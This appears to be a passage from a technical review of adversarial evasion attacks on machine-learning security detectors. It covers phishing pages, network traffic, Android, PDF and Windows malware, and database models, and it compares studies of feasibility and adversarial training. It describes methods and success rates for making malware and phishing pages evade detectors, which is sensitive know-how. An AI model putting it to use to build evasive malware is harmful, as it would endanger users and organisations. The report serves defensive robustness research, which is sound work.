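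In the 2026 study, repair lowered the reported accuracy in all 27 combinations of data, model and budget, but in the 2021 phishing experiment it raised accuracy. The two studies count infeasible rows differently. Suppose 40 of 100 attacked rows cannot be repaired, and 45 of the other 60 fool the model. The 2021 method counts the 40 unrepaired rows as correct answers, which gives an accuracy of 55%, while the 2026 method omits them, which gives 25%. Reporting the share of all attacked rows that are feasible and fool the model, here 45%, would make such results easier to compare.

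### The same attacks with and without constraints

Also in November 2026, Silva and colleagues published a direct comparison of attacks with and without structural constraints. They used their testing tool, AURORA, on an intrusion detector built with CatBoost, another method based on decision trees. The detector used four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. Without an attack, it was 99.3% accurate on a sample of 1,000 records.

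Two of the attacks, HopSkipJump and BoundaryAttack, need only the model's predictions. Silva and colleagues ran each once without constraints and once with a final step that rounded integer features to whole numbers and kept one category per categorical feature. They also ran A2PM, which produces valid tabular data from the start. In a separate test, they used each attack to try to make 737 malicious records look benign.

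| Attack | Constraints | Accuracy under attack | Malicious records labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 18.8% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | structural | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| BoundaryAttack | none | 31.2% | 100% |
| BoundaryAttack | structural | 90.1% | 12.2% |
| A2PM | structural | 11.3% | 84.5% |

Constraints seem to protect the detector considerably against HopSkipJump and BoundaryAttack. HopSkipJump changed the detector's answer on 81.8% of records without constraints and on 42.9% with them, but some of this difference again comes from repairs that undid the attack. The unconstrained version gave the connection-state inputs, which must each be 0 or 1, values as high as 247,739, and the constrained version corrected such values only after the attack had finished.

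A2PM reduced the detector's accuracy more than either unconstrained attack did, and it took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. An unconstrained attacker could have made the same changes, so the other two attacks had not found the detector's worst case. Structural constraints gave this detector little protection against an attack designed to satisfy them.

Relational constraints might have protected the model better. AURORA does not check whether the protocol, connection state and other values are compatible, and Silva and colleagues leave such rules to future work. Some of A2PM's changes may also be useless to an attacker, since a network attack that depends on one protocol may not work over another.

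AURORA combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, giving less weight to examples that lie implausibly far from the original. This adjustment cut the unconstrained HopSkipJump attack's 81.8% to 0.12%. AURORA gave the detector a worst-case score of 73 ("robust") with only unconstrained attacks and 13 ("not robust") with the constrained attacks and A2PM.

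## Can an example that satisfies the known constraints be built in practice?

The success rates in the previous section count rows of numbers that pass a check, but an attacker needs a page, a program or a stream of traffic. The surest way to find out whether a row corresponds to one of these is to try to build it. Researchers who tried this got about half of a small set of phishing pages past a detector, and did better with Android apps. But some attacks that seemed successful when only the numbers were checked produced apps that crashed, or traffic that lost its effect once it was saved to a file.

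### Eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive of reported scams. Their neural network judges a page by ten features. Its training data came without the original pages or the program that extracts the features, so the team wrote its own extractor. The network detected all 11 phishing pages. The team then ran several attacks on each page's features and tried by hand to make the real page match each attack's output.

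With the best attacks, the team built evasive versions of six of the 11 pages, and these looked the same as the originals. The other attempts failed either because the team could not build a page with the required features or because the detector still caught it.

Structural rules made some attacks buildable immediately. Plain PGD can set an address's length to a fractional number of characters, while TabPGD uses only whole numbers within a legal range. Changing fewer features also helped, partly because the team had fewer parts of each page to edit. The small perturbation budget helped too, since a large change to an address might require buying a new domain.

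Adding the mined relational rules brought no further gain. The rules captured coarse relations, such as the limit that an address's length places on its number of digits, but not subtler ones between the shares of different kinds of links. For example, one of the detector's features is a coarse code that depends on those shares, and when the code is 1, the shares of empty and external links must add up to less than 30%. A solver without this rule can return a row that breaks it, which no page will match.

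Eleven pages are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of phishing pages, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 83%. The comparison between attacks with and without mined rules is even less certain. On the phishing test data, at most 49.6% of the sparse attack's rows both satisfied the mined rules and fooled the network before the solver's repairs, and 58.5% did afterwards. A gain of nine percentage points is about one page in 11, so the study could easily have missed it. The gain on the test data may also be illusory, because a row counts as a success only if it satisfies the same rules that the solver enforces.

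The attack's designers also decided which pages they could build. A more skilled web developer might have been able to build more, and a deployed phishing filter might have caught pages that the ten-feature network missed. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that real systems combine models with other tools, such as rules written by experts.

### Changing few features as a substitute for unknown rules

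The original page is real, so it satisfies every true rule of its domain, including rules that nobody has written down. An attack can break a rule about two features only by changing at least one of them. Suppose an attack changes $k$ of a detector's ten features, chosen at random. The probability that it leaves both features of a particular rule alone is

$$\frac{(10-k)(9-k)}{90}$$

This is 47% if the attack changes three features and 2% if it changes eight. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' three datasets, successful feasible attacks changed 15% to 30% of the features on average. Freezing unimportant features cut the number of changes by up to half.

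Real attacks don't change features at random, and the most influential features may be the ones that rules tie together. But changing a feature does not always break the rules that involve it, because an inequality with enough slack still holds after small changes in any direction. The phishing page described earlier had an address of 112 characters, 15 of them digits. The attack changed both counts by one, so the address still had far fewer digits than characters, as the rule requires.

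Small, sparse changes therefore preserve many relational constraints even when no one has listed them, but they help much less with structural constraints. Changing only the mailto feature, from 0 to 0.5, still produces an illegal example. This fits the phishing study, where the team had to enforce the structural rules explicitly but saw no measurable benefit from the mined relational rules.

The substitute fails when a rule has little slack. Suppose 20 of a page's 100 links are empty and nine are external. The two shares add up to 29%, so the coarse code can be 1. An attack that raises the external share by two percentage points makes only a small change to one feature, but it brings the total to 31%. The row is then impossible if the code stays at 1.

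An exact equation allows no deviation. In the flow record (2000, 10, 200), lowering only the total to 1,830 evades the invented detector from the earlier sections by reducing the score from 0.25 to −0.005. But 10 connections of 200 bytes still carry 2,000 bytes. Changing only one of the three values breaks the equation, so any other possible record must differ from the original in at least two, as (1600, 10, 160) does.

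Minimising the number of changed features favours the impossible record. When many equations link the features, sparsity is therefore a poor substitute for enforcing the rules and can lead the attack away from feasible records. In the botnet data, for example, a feasible attack has to update every total, minimum and maximum that an added connection affects, however many features that changes.

### 170,000 Android apps

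Pierazzi and colleagues built adversarial apps on a much larger scale. They collected 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They counted an app as malicious if at least four commercial scanners flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. They trained two detectors, DREBIN and its hardened version, Sec-SVM, on a random two thirds of the apps.

The remaining third included 5,952 malicious apps. DREBIN detected 5,330 of them. Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, detected 4,108, so it missed 31% of the malware before any attack. The team attacked only the detected apps. It ran both low-confidence attacks and high-confidence ones, which continued until an app's score was well inside the range of harmless apps.

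| Detector | Attack | Apps attacked | Altered without tool errors | Evasion among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps that the editing software failed to process. Counting those as failed attacks gives success rates between 73.3% and 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues exclude them because they attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker could fix. But the failures were more common against Sec-SVM, a hardened detector that forces an attacker to change more features. Sec-SVM may therefore have made evasion harder in practice, even though every app that the software could process evaded it.

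Altering an app never took more than 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The full experiment took about a month.

Side-effect features, the extra changes that come with an edit to a real object, were a central difficulty. The team measured the likely side effects of each edit in advance and discarded edits that would make an app look more malicious overall. The attack then selected the edits with the greatest expected benefit, applied them together and tested the finished app on the detector.

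Pierazzi and colleagues designed the edits to preserve the malicious behaviour. To check the results, they installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They call this a smoke test, which can reveal serious damage but cannot cover everything an app does.

### Did the altered apps still work?

Scano, Soi and colleagues retested the same attack with a stricter check in *DroidBreaker* (June 2026). They selected 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught, then ran the original and altered versions of a random 50 on a real phone for four minutes per pair. An altered app passed if it did not crash and still made the system calls observed in the original.

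The released code built only four of the 100 apps when attacking DREBIN and none when attacking Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues traced the problem to an incompatibility between two parts of the software. After they fixed it, the attack built every app and each one evaded detection, but none of the 50 they tested ran properly. A second fix stopped the crashes.

| Attack on DREBIN and Sec-SVM | Installed | Ran without a fatal error | Kept observed behaviour |
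|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, released code | 4 of 4 built | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one fix | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two fixes | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack. Depending on which figure is correct, 12 or 18 of the 50 apps evaded detection, installed and ran but no longer showed all of their original behaviour. A test that stopped at installation would have counted these apps as successes.

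The retest also showed many more side effects than predicted. The edits changed an average of 20.7 features instead of 5.0 in the attack on DREBIN, and 26.6 instead of 13.3 in the attack on Sec-SVM. The predictions omitted the supporting code that the editing software added with each change. The extra features did not stop the apps from evading the detectors, but the edits altered an average of 913.5 components per app and made the apps 24% larger.

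Scano and colleagues' attack, DroidBreaker, makes smaller edits. It evaded both detectors on every app while changing an average of 1.0 features against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. It altered 8.6 components per app and increased app size by 0.17%. More of its apps kept their behaviour, which suggests that sparse changes protect a program's function as well as the relations between its features. However, the two attacks also use different kinds of edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

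The attack may not have caused the four DroidBreaker apps to fail the check. Two of them also broke when the team unpacked and rebuilt them without any changes. For the other two, the monitoring software could not reconstruct the full list of calls. The check can also be too lenient, because it does not test harmful behaviour that does not appear within four minutes. *Tarallo* (2025) studies Windows malware detectors that monitor what a program does. It ran each original and modified sample five times in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but warns that some software shows only part of its behaviour there.

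DroidBreaker also has a version that can only query the detector. With 40 queries, it evaded DREBIN on 94% of the apps, compared with 84% for AdvDroidZero, an earlier query-only attack. When Scano and colleagues adjusted for the share of altered apps that still worked, the rates fell to 86% for DroidBreaker and 48% for AdvDroidZero. The adjustment multiplies two averages, so it assumes that broken apps evade the detector as often as working ones.

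The team also submitted DroidBreaker's apps to about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. In a control test that changed only the apps' digital signatures, 22% flagged them. The attack therefore reduced detection by commercial scanners, although part of the drop came from the new signatures.

Some failures have nothing to do with the quality of the tools. *Phantomware* (2026), which generates training data for malware detectors, makes this point formally. Let $\mathcal{V}(m)$ be the set of all working variants of a malicious program $m$, and let $D(v)$ be 1 if the detector flags a variant $v$ and 0 if it does not. The variants that would serve the attacker are

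$$\{v \in \mathcal{V}(m) : D(v) = 0\}$$

The set of working variants that evade the detector can be empty, in which case no search will succeed. When an experiment fails to produce an evasive program, it is unclear whether none exists or the attack was too weak. The same is true of the five phishing pages that never evaded the detector.

### Network traffic that has to be saved and sent

A simple way to test whether a network attack is realizable is to write the altered traffic to a file, read it back and run the detector again. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, did this with examples from PANDA, an earlier attack that represents 235 packets as an image of 235 by 235 pixels. Each row is a packet, and each pixel is one bit of information about it. The attack changes only the 32 columns that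 encode the time between packets.

The altered images clearly shifted the detector's score in memory, but the scores returned almost to their original, malicious values after the traffic was saved and read back. This happened even though a valid image of this kind converts back into packets exactly, which seems to avoid the usual difficulty of turning features into real objects. Bunzel and Siwakoti, who ran the test, attribute the loss of effect to two requirements of the file: times must be whole numbers of microseconds, and timestamps must move forward. The first is a structural constraint, while the second relates the times of different packets.

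The attack's formula also suggests a problem with converting the altered images back to packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti used a step of 0.5 on pixels that start at 0 or 1, so after clipping, every pixel that changes becomes exactly 0.5. The conversion is exact for images whose pixels are all 0 or 1, but an image with any changed pixel no longer meets that condition.

This also weakens the evidence for their proposed defences. One detector recognised 99.7% of adversarial examples, but the team tested it on images in memory that could not have come from real network traffic. The other recognised 98.6% of examples that had been saved to a file. Those examples correspond to real traffic, but they had probably lost most of their ability to evade the original detector.

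*PLAA* (You, 2026) instead builds adversarial traffic from the start, one packet at a time, and checks at each stage that it still serves the original attack. The method evaded research detectors 92.78% of the time on average across three public datasets. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes a more restricted attack, in which the attacker can modify only outgoing packets and only as they are sent. That attack evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

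*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also argues that feature-space success rates "systematically overestimate" those an attacker could realize, because of side effects. The PANDA result fits this view, but the Android results show that the two rates can be nearly equal. DroidBreaker evaded both detectors on every app, as did a feature-space attack, and both attacks changed the same number of features. The difference depends on how precisely an attacker can edit the object, and a weak feature-space attack can even understate the risk.

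An attacker who uses only genuine objects avoids the problem. Nassiri and colleagues tested this approach, alongside unconstrained changes to features, by choosing which real, unmodified flows a tabular foundation model received as its labelled examples. Every such flow is realizable because it has already occurred. However, the attack requires influence over the model's examples, which an outsider who only sends traffic may not have.

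### Attacks on databases under integrity rules

Many organisations keep their data in several linked tables, and the links have their own rules. For instance, a table of orders may identify each customer by a foreign key, here a number that refers to a row in a table of customers. Relational deep learning turns the whole database into a graph, with rows as nodes and foreign keys as links, and trains a neural network on it.

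Gany, Cautis and Maniu (2026), in *Structural Adversarial Attacks on Relational Deep Learning under Integrity Constraints*, studied an attacker who knows how the graph and the model work but can act only on the database. The attacker changes which rows the foreign keys refer to, within a limit on changes across the whole database. Each change must preserve three integrity rules:

- A foreign key must refer to a row that exists.
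- It must refer to exactly one row.
- Functional dependencies must still hold.

*Is Fixing Schema Graphs Necessary?* (2026) defines a functional dependency $X \to Y$ to mean that each value of $X$ has exactly one corresponding value of $Y$. Suppose the orders table also stores each customer's country, so that the customer number determines the country. If customer 7's other orders list Norway, the attacker cannot reassign an Austrian order to customer 7 and leave the country unchanged.

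The word "structural" in the paper's title refers to the structure of the graph, meaning which rows are connected, and not to structural constraints on single features. The first two of the three integrity rules resemble structural constraints because they limit one field to a single value from a permitted list. Functional dependencies are relational constraints and can involve several rows. Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) use "structural" in a similar way for intrusion detectors that analyse traffic as a graph.

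The number of permitted combinations is too large to search exhaustively. The effects of separate changes also cannot be added together, because the network passes information along the links and one change can alter the effect of another. Gany and colleagues therefore compared seven approximate methods on rel-f1, a public benchmark made from Formula 1 racing data. Two of the methods chose changes at random and five used gradients.

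The gradient methods consistently did more damage than random changes when the model predicted a number, but their advantage was smaller when it predicted a class. Gany and colleagues explain that few labels flipped and that class predictions were more stable under small changes. Any shift in a predicted number counts as damage, but a class label changes only when the score crosses a boundary.

Because the attacker edits the database rather than the graph, every permitted change produces an input that the model could really receive. Integrity rules keep a database consistent but do not check that its contents are true, so a database can accept an order assigned to the wrong customer. To make such a change, an attacker would still need permission to alter the records, or a way to get false references entered through ordinary use.

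## Does training on infeasible examples protect against feasible ones?

Training on infeasible examples can protect a model against feasible ones, but not reliably. An example that no attacker could produce can still be useful for training. In the main study of the question, training on infeasible examples protected botnet detectors completely, text classifiers partly and a Windows malware detector hardly at all. Experiments on PDF and Android malware suggest that enforcing a few well-chosen constraints during training can recover much of the missing protection.

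### Why a defender might drop the requirement

The standard form of adversarial hardening, called adversarial training, solves a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{\delta \in S}\, L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training inputs, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th input and its correct class. For each input, an attack looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss the most. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The attack has to run again as the parameters change, so a slow attack makes training slow.

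Two simpler methods run the attack less often. Adversarial retraining generates examples once, adds them to the data and trains the model again. Adversarial fine-tuning trains on ordinary data first and uses adversarial examples only in later epochs (passes through the data).

A model that resists every change in $S$ also resists the feasible ones, by the set-inclusion bound. But training corrects the model only on the examples the attack finds, so it may still make mistakes on others, including feasible ones.

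Dyrmishi and colleagues studied hardening and measured how long different attacks take to produce one example. They call an attack realistic if its examples meet the domain's requirements, and unrealistic otherwise.

| Task | Attack | Realistic | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | no | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | yes | 0.70 | 4.7 |
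| Botnet traffic | PGD | no | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD | no | 0.002 | 1 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | no | 36 | 18,000 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

AIMED is slow because it modifies real program files and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. It would need about 19 hours to make 1,500 examples, while PGD would need three seconds. Repeating the AIMED attack in each of ten training epochs would take more than a week.

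Realistic attacks also take more work to set up. Standard software libraries include PGD, but to use MoEvA2, someone must write down the constraints. Researchers who run a malware attack must isolate it from their own systems.

MoEvA2 respects the written constraints but edits only feature vectors, so Dyrmishi and colleagues count its malware examples as unrealistic. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, a later paper from the same research group, cites their study to support using constrained feature-space attacks to assess robustness "at a fraction of the cost" of attacks on real objects. The study's malware timings do not support this for MoEvA2, which took about four fifths as long as AIMED.

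### Text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

For each task, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a realistic attack against an untreated model and against versions hardened on unrealistic and on realistic examples. Within a task, every method could generate the same number of examples. The table shows robust accuracy, using film reviews for the text task and the Neris botnet for the traffic task.

| Task and test attack | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
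|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% (PGD), 75.75% (MoEvA2) | 95.24% |

The unrealistic text attack, DeepWordBug, misspells influential words, for example changing "poorly" to "pKorly". TextFooler, which supplied the realistic training examples, and PWWS both replace words with near-synonyms. The team also tested classifiers for offensive tweets and for news articles. Across the three datasets, training on misspellings improved robustness against PWWS by 36% to 56% as much as training on synonyms did.

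Anyone can type "pKorly", so a misspelled review is realizable as long as readers still understand it, but it looks implausible. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. The text experiment is therefore more informative about plausibility than about feasibility.

The botnet experiment tests feasibility directly, because none of PGD's examples satisfied the domain constraints and all of FENCE's did. Training on either kind raised robust accuracy to 100% for all three botnets, from 0% for Neris, 84.85% for Rbot and 70.84% for Virut, though the paper's discussion gives 99.7% for PGD. Training with PGD also reduced ordinary performance less, as measured by ROC AUC, which scores how well a detector ranks malicious records above harmless ones (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing). For Virut, ROC AUC fell from 79.96 to 78.75 after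 training with PGD and to 71.91 after training with FENCE.

Robust accuracy here counts only attacked botnet records, so a detector that flagged nearly all traffic would also score highly. A score of 100% therefore does not show that these detectors are good. ROC AUC would not reveal excessive flagging because it does not depend on the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. Before any hardening, the Rbot detector had a ROC AUC of only 63.52, which is not much better than guessing.

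For Windows malware, the team hardened a random forest with 1,500 examples from each attack. The PGD examples produced a gain of 0.58 percentage points, or about six of the roughly 1,070 malicious programs. The constraint-satisfying examples from MoEvA2 did no better. AIMED's examples eliminated about four fifths of the errors and raised accuracy on unaltered programs from 90.60% to 91.20%.

Satisfying the written constraints was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for useful training examples. PGD's botnet examples broke the constraints but still protected the botnet detector, while MoEvA2's malware examples satisfied them but did not protect the malware detector. The malware constraints, taken from Simonetto and colleagues, were also a weak test of feasibility because they included only seven relations for Windows programs, while the detector used 24,222 features.

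Generating more unrealistic examples did not help close the gap either. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended training on misspellings from five epochs to 20 and raised the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. They conclude that unrealistic examples that do not help on a small scale will not help on a larger one.

### Direction and size of the changes

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that realistic and unrealistic attacks made to the same inputs. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

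$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The team also measured size, using the distance ratio from the earlier discussion of budgets, where 1 is the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic | Size, realistic |
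|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware, PGD and AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction, size and the features they change. The flow record (2000, 10, 200) shows why direction matters. Changing it to an impossible record, (1800, 11, 220), alters the three values by −10%, +10% and +10%, while changing it to a possible one, (1600, 10, 160), alters them by −20%, 0% and −20%. The cosine similarity of the two changes is zero.

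Both records evade the invented detector from the earlier sections. Suppose that retraining on the impossible record produces this new detector:

$$s = \frac{a}{2000} - 2\,\frac{b}{10} + 1.25\,\frac{c}{200}$$

The original record still scores 0.25, and the impossible record now scores 0.075, so the detector flags both. But the possible record still scores −0.2 and evades detection. Retraining has corrected only the mistake that no attacker could exploit. Adversarial training would attack the new detector again and might eventually correct the mistake on the possible record too.

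Direction and size do not fully explain the results. DeepWordBug's misspellings matched TextFooler's realistic attacks about as closely in direction as PGD matched FENCE, and more closely in size, yet training on them gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since DeepWordBug's examples formed tight clusters while TextFooler's were more spread out. For positive film reviews, one measure of spread was 71.7% higher for TextFooler.

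On the Neris and Virut data, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD did, although the paper describes the two attacks as similarly aggressive. Training on PGD examples may have worked anyway because both attacks exploited the same weakness. Each changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature, and a detector that relies less on that number is harder to fool with either attack.

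The average size of 42.26 for AIMED may also be misleading. The published standard deviations, 629.34 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED, appear to be swapped. If so, a few extreme programs probably account for most of AIMED's average.

### Other differences between the experiments

The three tasks differed in training method as well as data. The team used fine-tuning for text, full adversarial training for botnets and a single round of retraining for malware. The only complete success came from the most thorough of these methods, so comparisons between tasks are unreliable. Comparisons within each task are fairer because the team used the same procedure for realistic and unrealistic examples.

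PGD was also at a disadvantage on malware because it needs gradients, which a random forest does not provide. The team therefore ran it against a neural network and trained the forest on the resulting examples. An example that fools the network may not fool the forest, in which case training on it would do little to protect the forest. This cannot explain the whole failure, because MoEvA2 works on forests directly and its examples did not help either.

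The distance limits differed too. AIMED's largest changes were much larger than any that PGD made, so the experiment partly compares small changes with large ones. A defender who trains only on small changes may remain vulnerable to large ones, even if all the changes are feasible.

In the botnet experiment, the "realistic" attack also modified feature vectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that altered botnet traffic itself, so they used FENCE, whose examples are supposed to convert back into traffic. FENCE and PGD both follow the detector's gradient, so unsurprisingly they moved records in similar directions. The result shows that training on infeasible vectors can protect against feasible ones, but nobody tested the hardened detector on altered traffic.

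The realistic examples also resembled the test attack, which gave them an advantage unrelated to realism. The team used FENCE for both training and testing on botnets, and AIMED for both on malware. TextFooler and PWWS are different attacks, but both replace words with synonyms. Testing a hardened model against an attack unlike the one used in training would help separate the effect of realism from that of familiarity.

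### Conserved features in PDF malware

In an earlier study of PDF malware, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) compared detectors hardened on altered feature vectors with detectors hardened on real PDFs. They produced the real PDFs with EvadeML, an attack that modifies PDFs and checks in a sandbox that they remain malicious.

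All the detectors used the same general method of repeated retraining:

1. Train a detector.
2. Attack it, starting from malicious files in the training data.
3. Add the resulting examples to the training data and retrain.
4. Repeat until the attack finds nothing new or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The feature-space attack looked for a vector $x$ that combined a low maliciousness score $f(x)$ with a small change from the original vector $x_M$:

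$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the vector. This attack can produce vectors that no PDF has. As Tong and colleagues point out, adding an object to a file without changing anything else makes the file larger, but the attack could add the object and reduce the recorded size.

They then introduced conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without disabling the malicious function. A file that needs a script to do harm, for instance, must keep the parts that hold and run the script. The revised attack adds one condition,

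$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

where $S$ is now the set of conserved features. In this report's terms, the condition is a mutability constraint. The PDF format does not forbid the excluded changes, but the resulting file would be useless to the attacker. The revised attack can still combine the other features in impossible ways.

Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, examine how the parts of a PDF connect. Two versions of PDFRate examine the PDF's content and metadata, one with numerical features and one with binary features. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector.

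| Detector | Features | No hardening | Feature vectors | Vectors with conserved features | Real PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961 | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 135 | 2% | 100% | not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary | 135 | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Ordinary feature-space training was enough for PDFRate, but it protected SL2013 and Hidost much less than training on real files did. Constraining only the conserved features, eight for SL2013 and seven for Hidost, closed most or all of that gap.

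Robustness depended on which features were conserved. When the team protected only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, robustness reached 100% for SL2013 but only 53% for Hidost, below the 70% Hidost reached with no conserved features. A statistical method that selected eight features for their ability to separate malicious from harmless files found only three of SL2013's conserved features, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade.

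Training on unconstrained vectors also made some detectors less accurate on ordinary files. Hidost detected noticeably fewer malicious files at false-alarm rates below 1%. The numerical PDFRate detector reached 100% robustness, but its ROC AUC fell slightly below 99%, compared with more than 99.99% after training on real files. With conserved features, the binary PDFRate detector remained fully robust and made fewer errors at low false-alarm rates than after unconstrained training.

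Tong and colleagues then ran attacks that the detectors had not met in training. The detectors hardened with EvadeML, which had done so well against EvadeML, often failed:

- MalGAN, which adds features with the help of a neural network, evaded most of them on every file. It never evaded the detectors trained with conserved features.
- A strengthened attack that imitates harmless files largely evaded the numerical PDFRate detector hardened on real PDFs, but not the version hardened on feature vectors.
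- An attack on a bug in PDFRate's feature extractor reduced the robustness of the numerical detector hardened on real PDFs to about 30%. The version trained on feature vectors stayed at 100%.

Training on real files from one attack thus made the detectors more resistant to that attack, while feature-space training gave broader protection. One possible reason is that a feature-space attack is not limited to the edits one program can make. The team also used only 40 starting files for EvadeML to save time, which may have contributed to the difference. The MalGAN result is weaker evidence about real files because MalGAN produced feature vectors. Tong and colleagues treat the attack as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker could reproduce by adding objects to a PDF.

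AIMED's 95.24% in the Windows experiment may therefore overstate the general benefit of training on realistic examples, since it measures protection only against more examples from AIMED.

### Learning constraints for Android hardening

Conserved features limit what an attack may change, but Android features also depend on each other. In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) learned these dependencies from apps and used them to make training examples without building any apps.

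*Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (Bostani, 2025) explains the method in detail. PGD first selects candidate features to add to a malicious app. For each candidate, the program also adds the features that always accompany it according to the learned dependencies, plus one that often does. If several features are strongly associated with the candidate, the program chooses the one most useful to the attack. For features that are counts rather than 0 or 1, a regression model estimates suitable values. If a candidate and its dependent features don't fit the budget together, the program adds none of them.

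The experiment isolates the effect of constraints better than the comparison by Dyrmishi and colleagues. It trains the same neural networks, under the same budget, with PGD examples that either satisfy the learned dependencies or ignore them. Each epoch turns half of the training malware into adversarial examples and leaves the rest unchanged. The test attack modifies real apps by inserting code from harmless ones.

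Training with the learned constraints protected better than training with an ordinary distance limit or with a more refined method that sets different limits for different features. In a separate experiment, Bostani and colleagues report that retraining improved robustness by 77.9% against apps altered in ways unknown to the defender. Training was up to 70 times faster than with examples built as real apps.

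The learned constraints are far from complete. On average, examples from the realistic attack satisfied only 73.8% of them, against 44.6% for ordinary PGD. Bostani expects some real apps to break the rules because the program learned them from a limited sample. An incomplete rule does less harm in training than in a security test, where it can make the test miss a real attack. If training leaves out that attack, the model may still learn to resist it from similar examples.

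The comparison gives the defender some advance knowledge. Bostani set each budget to the average number of features that the test attack needed to add, such as 30 for one detector and six for another. A defender facing an unknown attacker would have to guess these numbers.

### When realizable examples help

Research on Android malware suggests that realizability is only one of several properties that determine whether hardening works. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) introduced Rubik, a framework for testing these properties together by varying the data, features, type of classifier and training settings. In the revised version of November 2025, they conclude that realizable examples offer "only conditional robustness benefits".

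The Rubik study contrasts this with two earlier studies that credited realizable examples with improving robustness: the comparison by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, which adds adversarial training experiments to the Android work of Pierazzi and colleagues. The Rubik study does agree with the extended version that realizable examples help a detector keep its accuracy on unaltered apps. It attributes the same finding to Lucas, Pai and colleagues, who studied detectors that read a program's bytes directly in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*.

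The Rubik study also disputes the claim that adding more adversarial examples doesn't help. It found that more examples can improve robustness considerably, and that the ratio of adversarial to ordinary examples controls the balance between robustness and accuracy. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Dyrmishi and colleagues, for relying on basic retraining. Both findings could be correct, since extra examples are unlikely to help a random forest that learns nothing from the first 1,500 but may help a neural network that faces new attacks throughout training.

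The Rubik study reports that hardening works better when a detector has a small number of features that are often active, if the model and the training attack are well matched. The earlier experiments loosely fit this pattern. Unconstrained training worked for detectors with 135 and 756 features, partly helped those with 961 and 6,087, and failed for the Windows detector with 24,222. These detectors also differ in data, model and training method, so the number of features may not be the cause.

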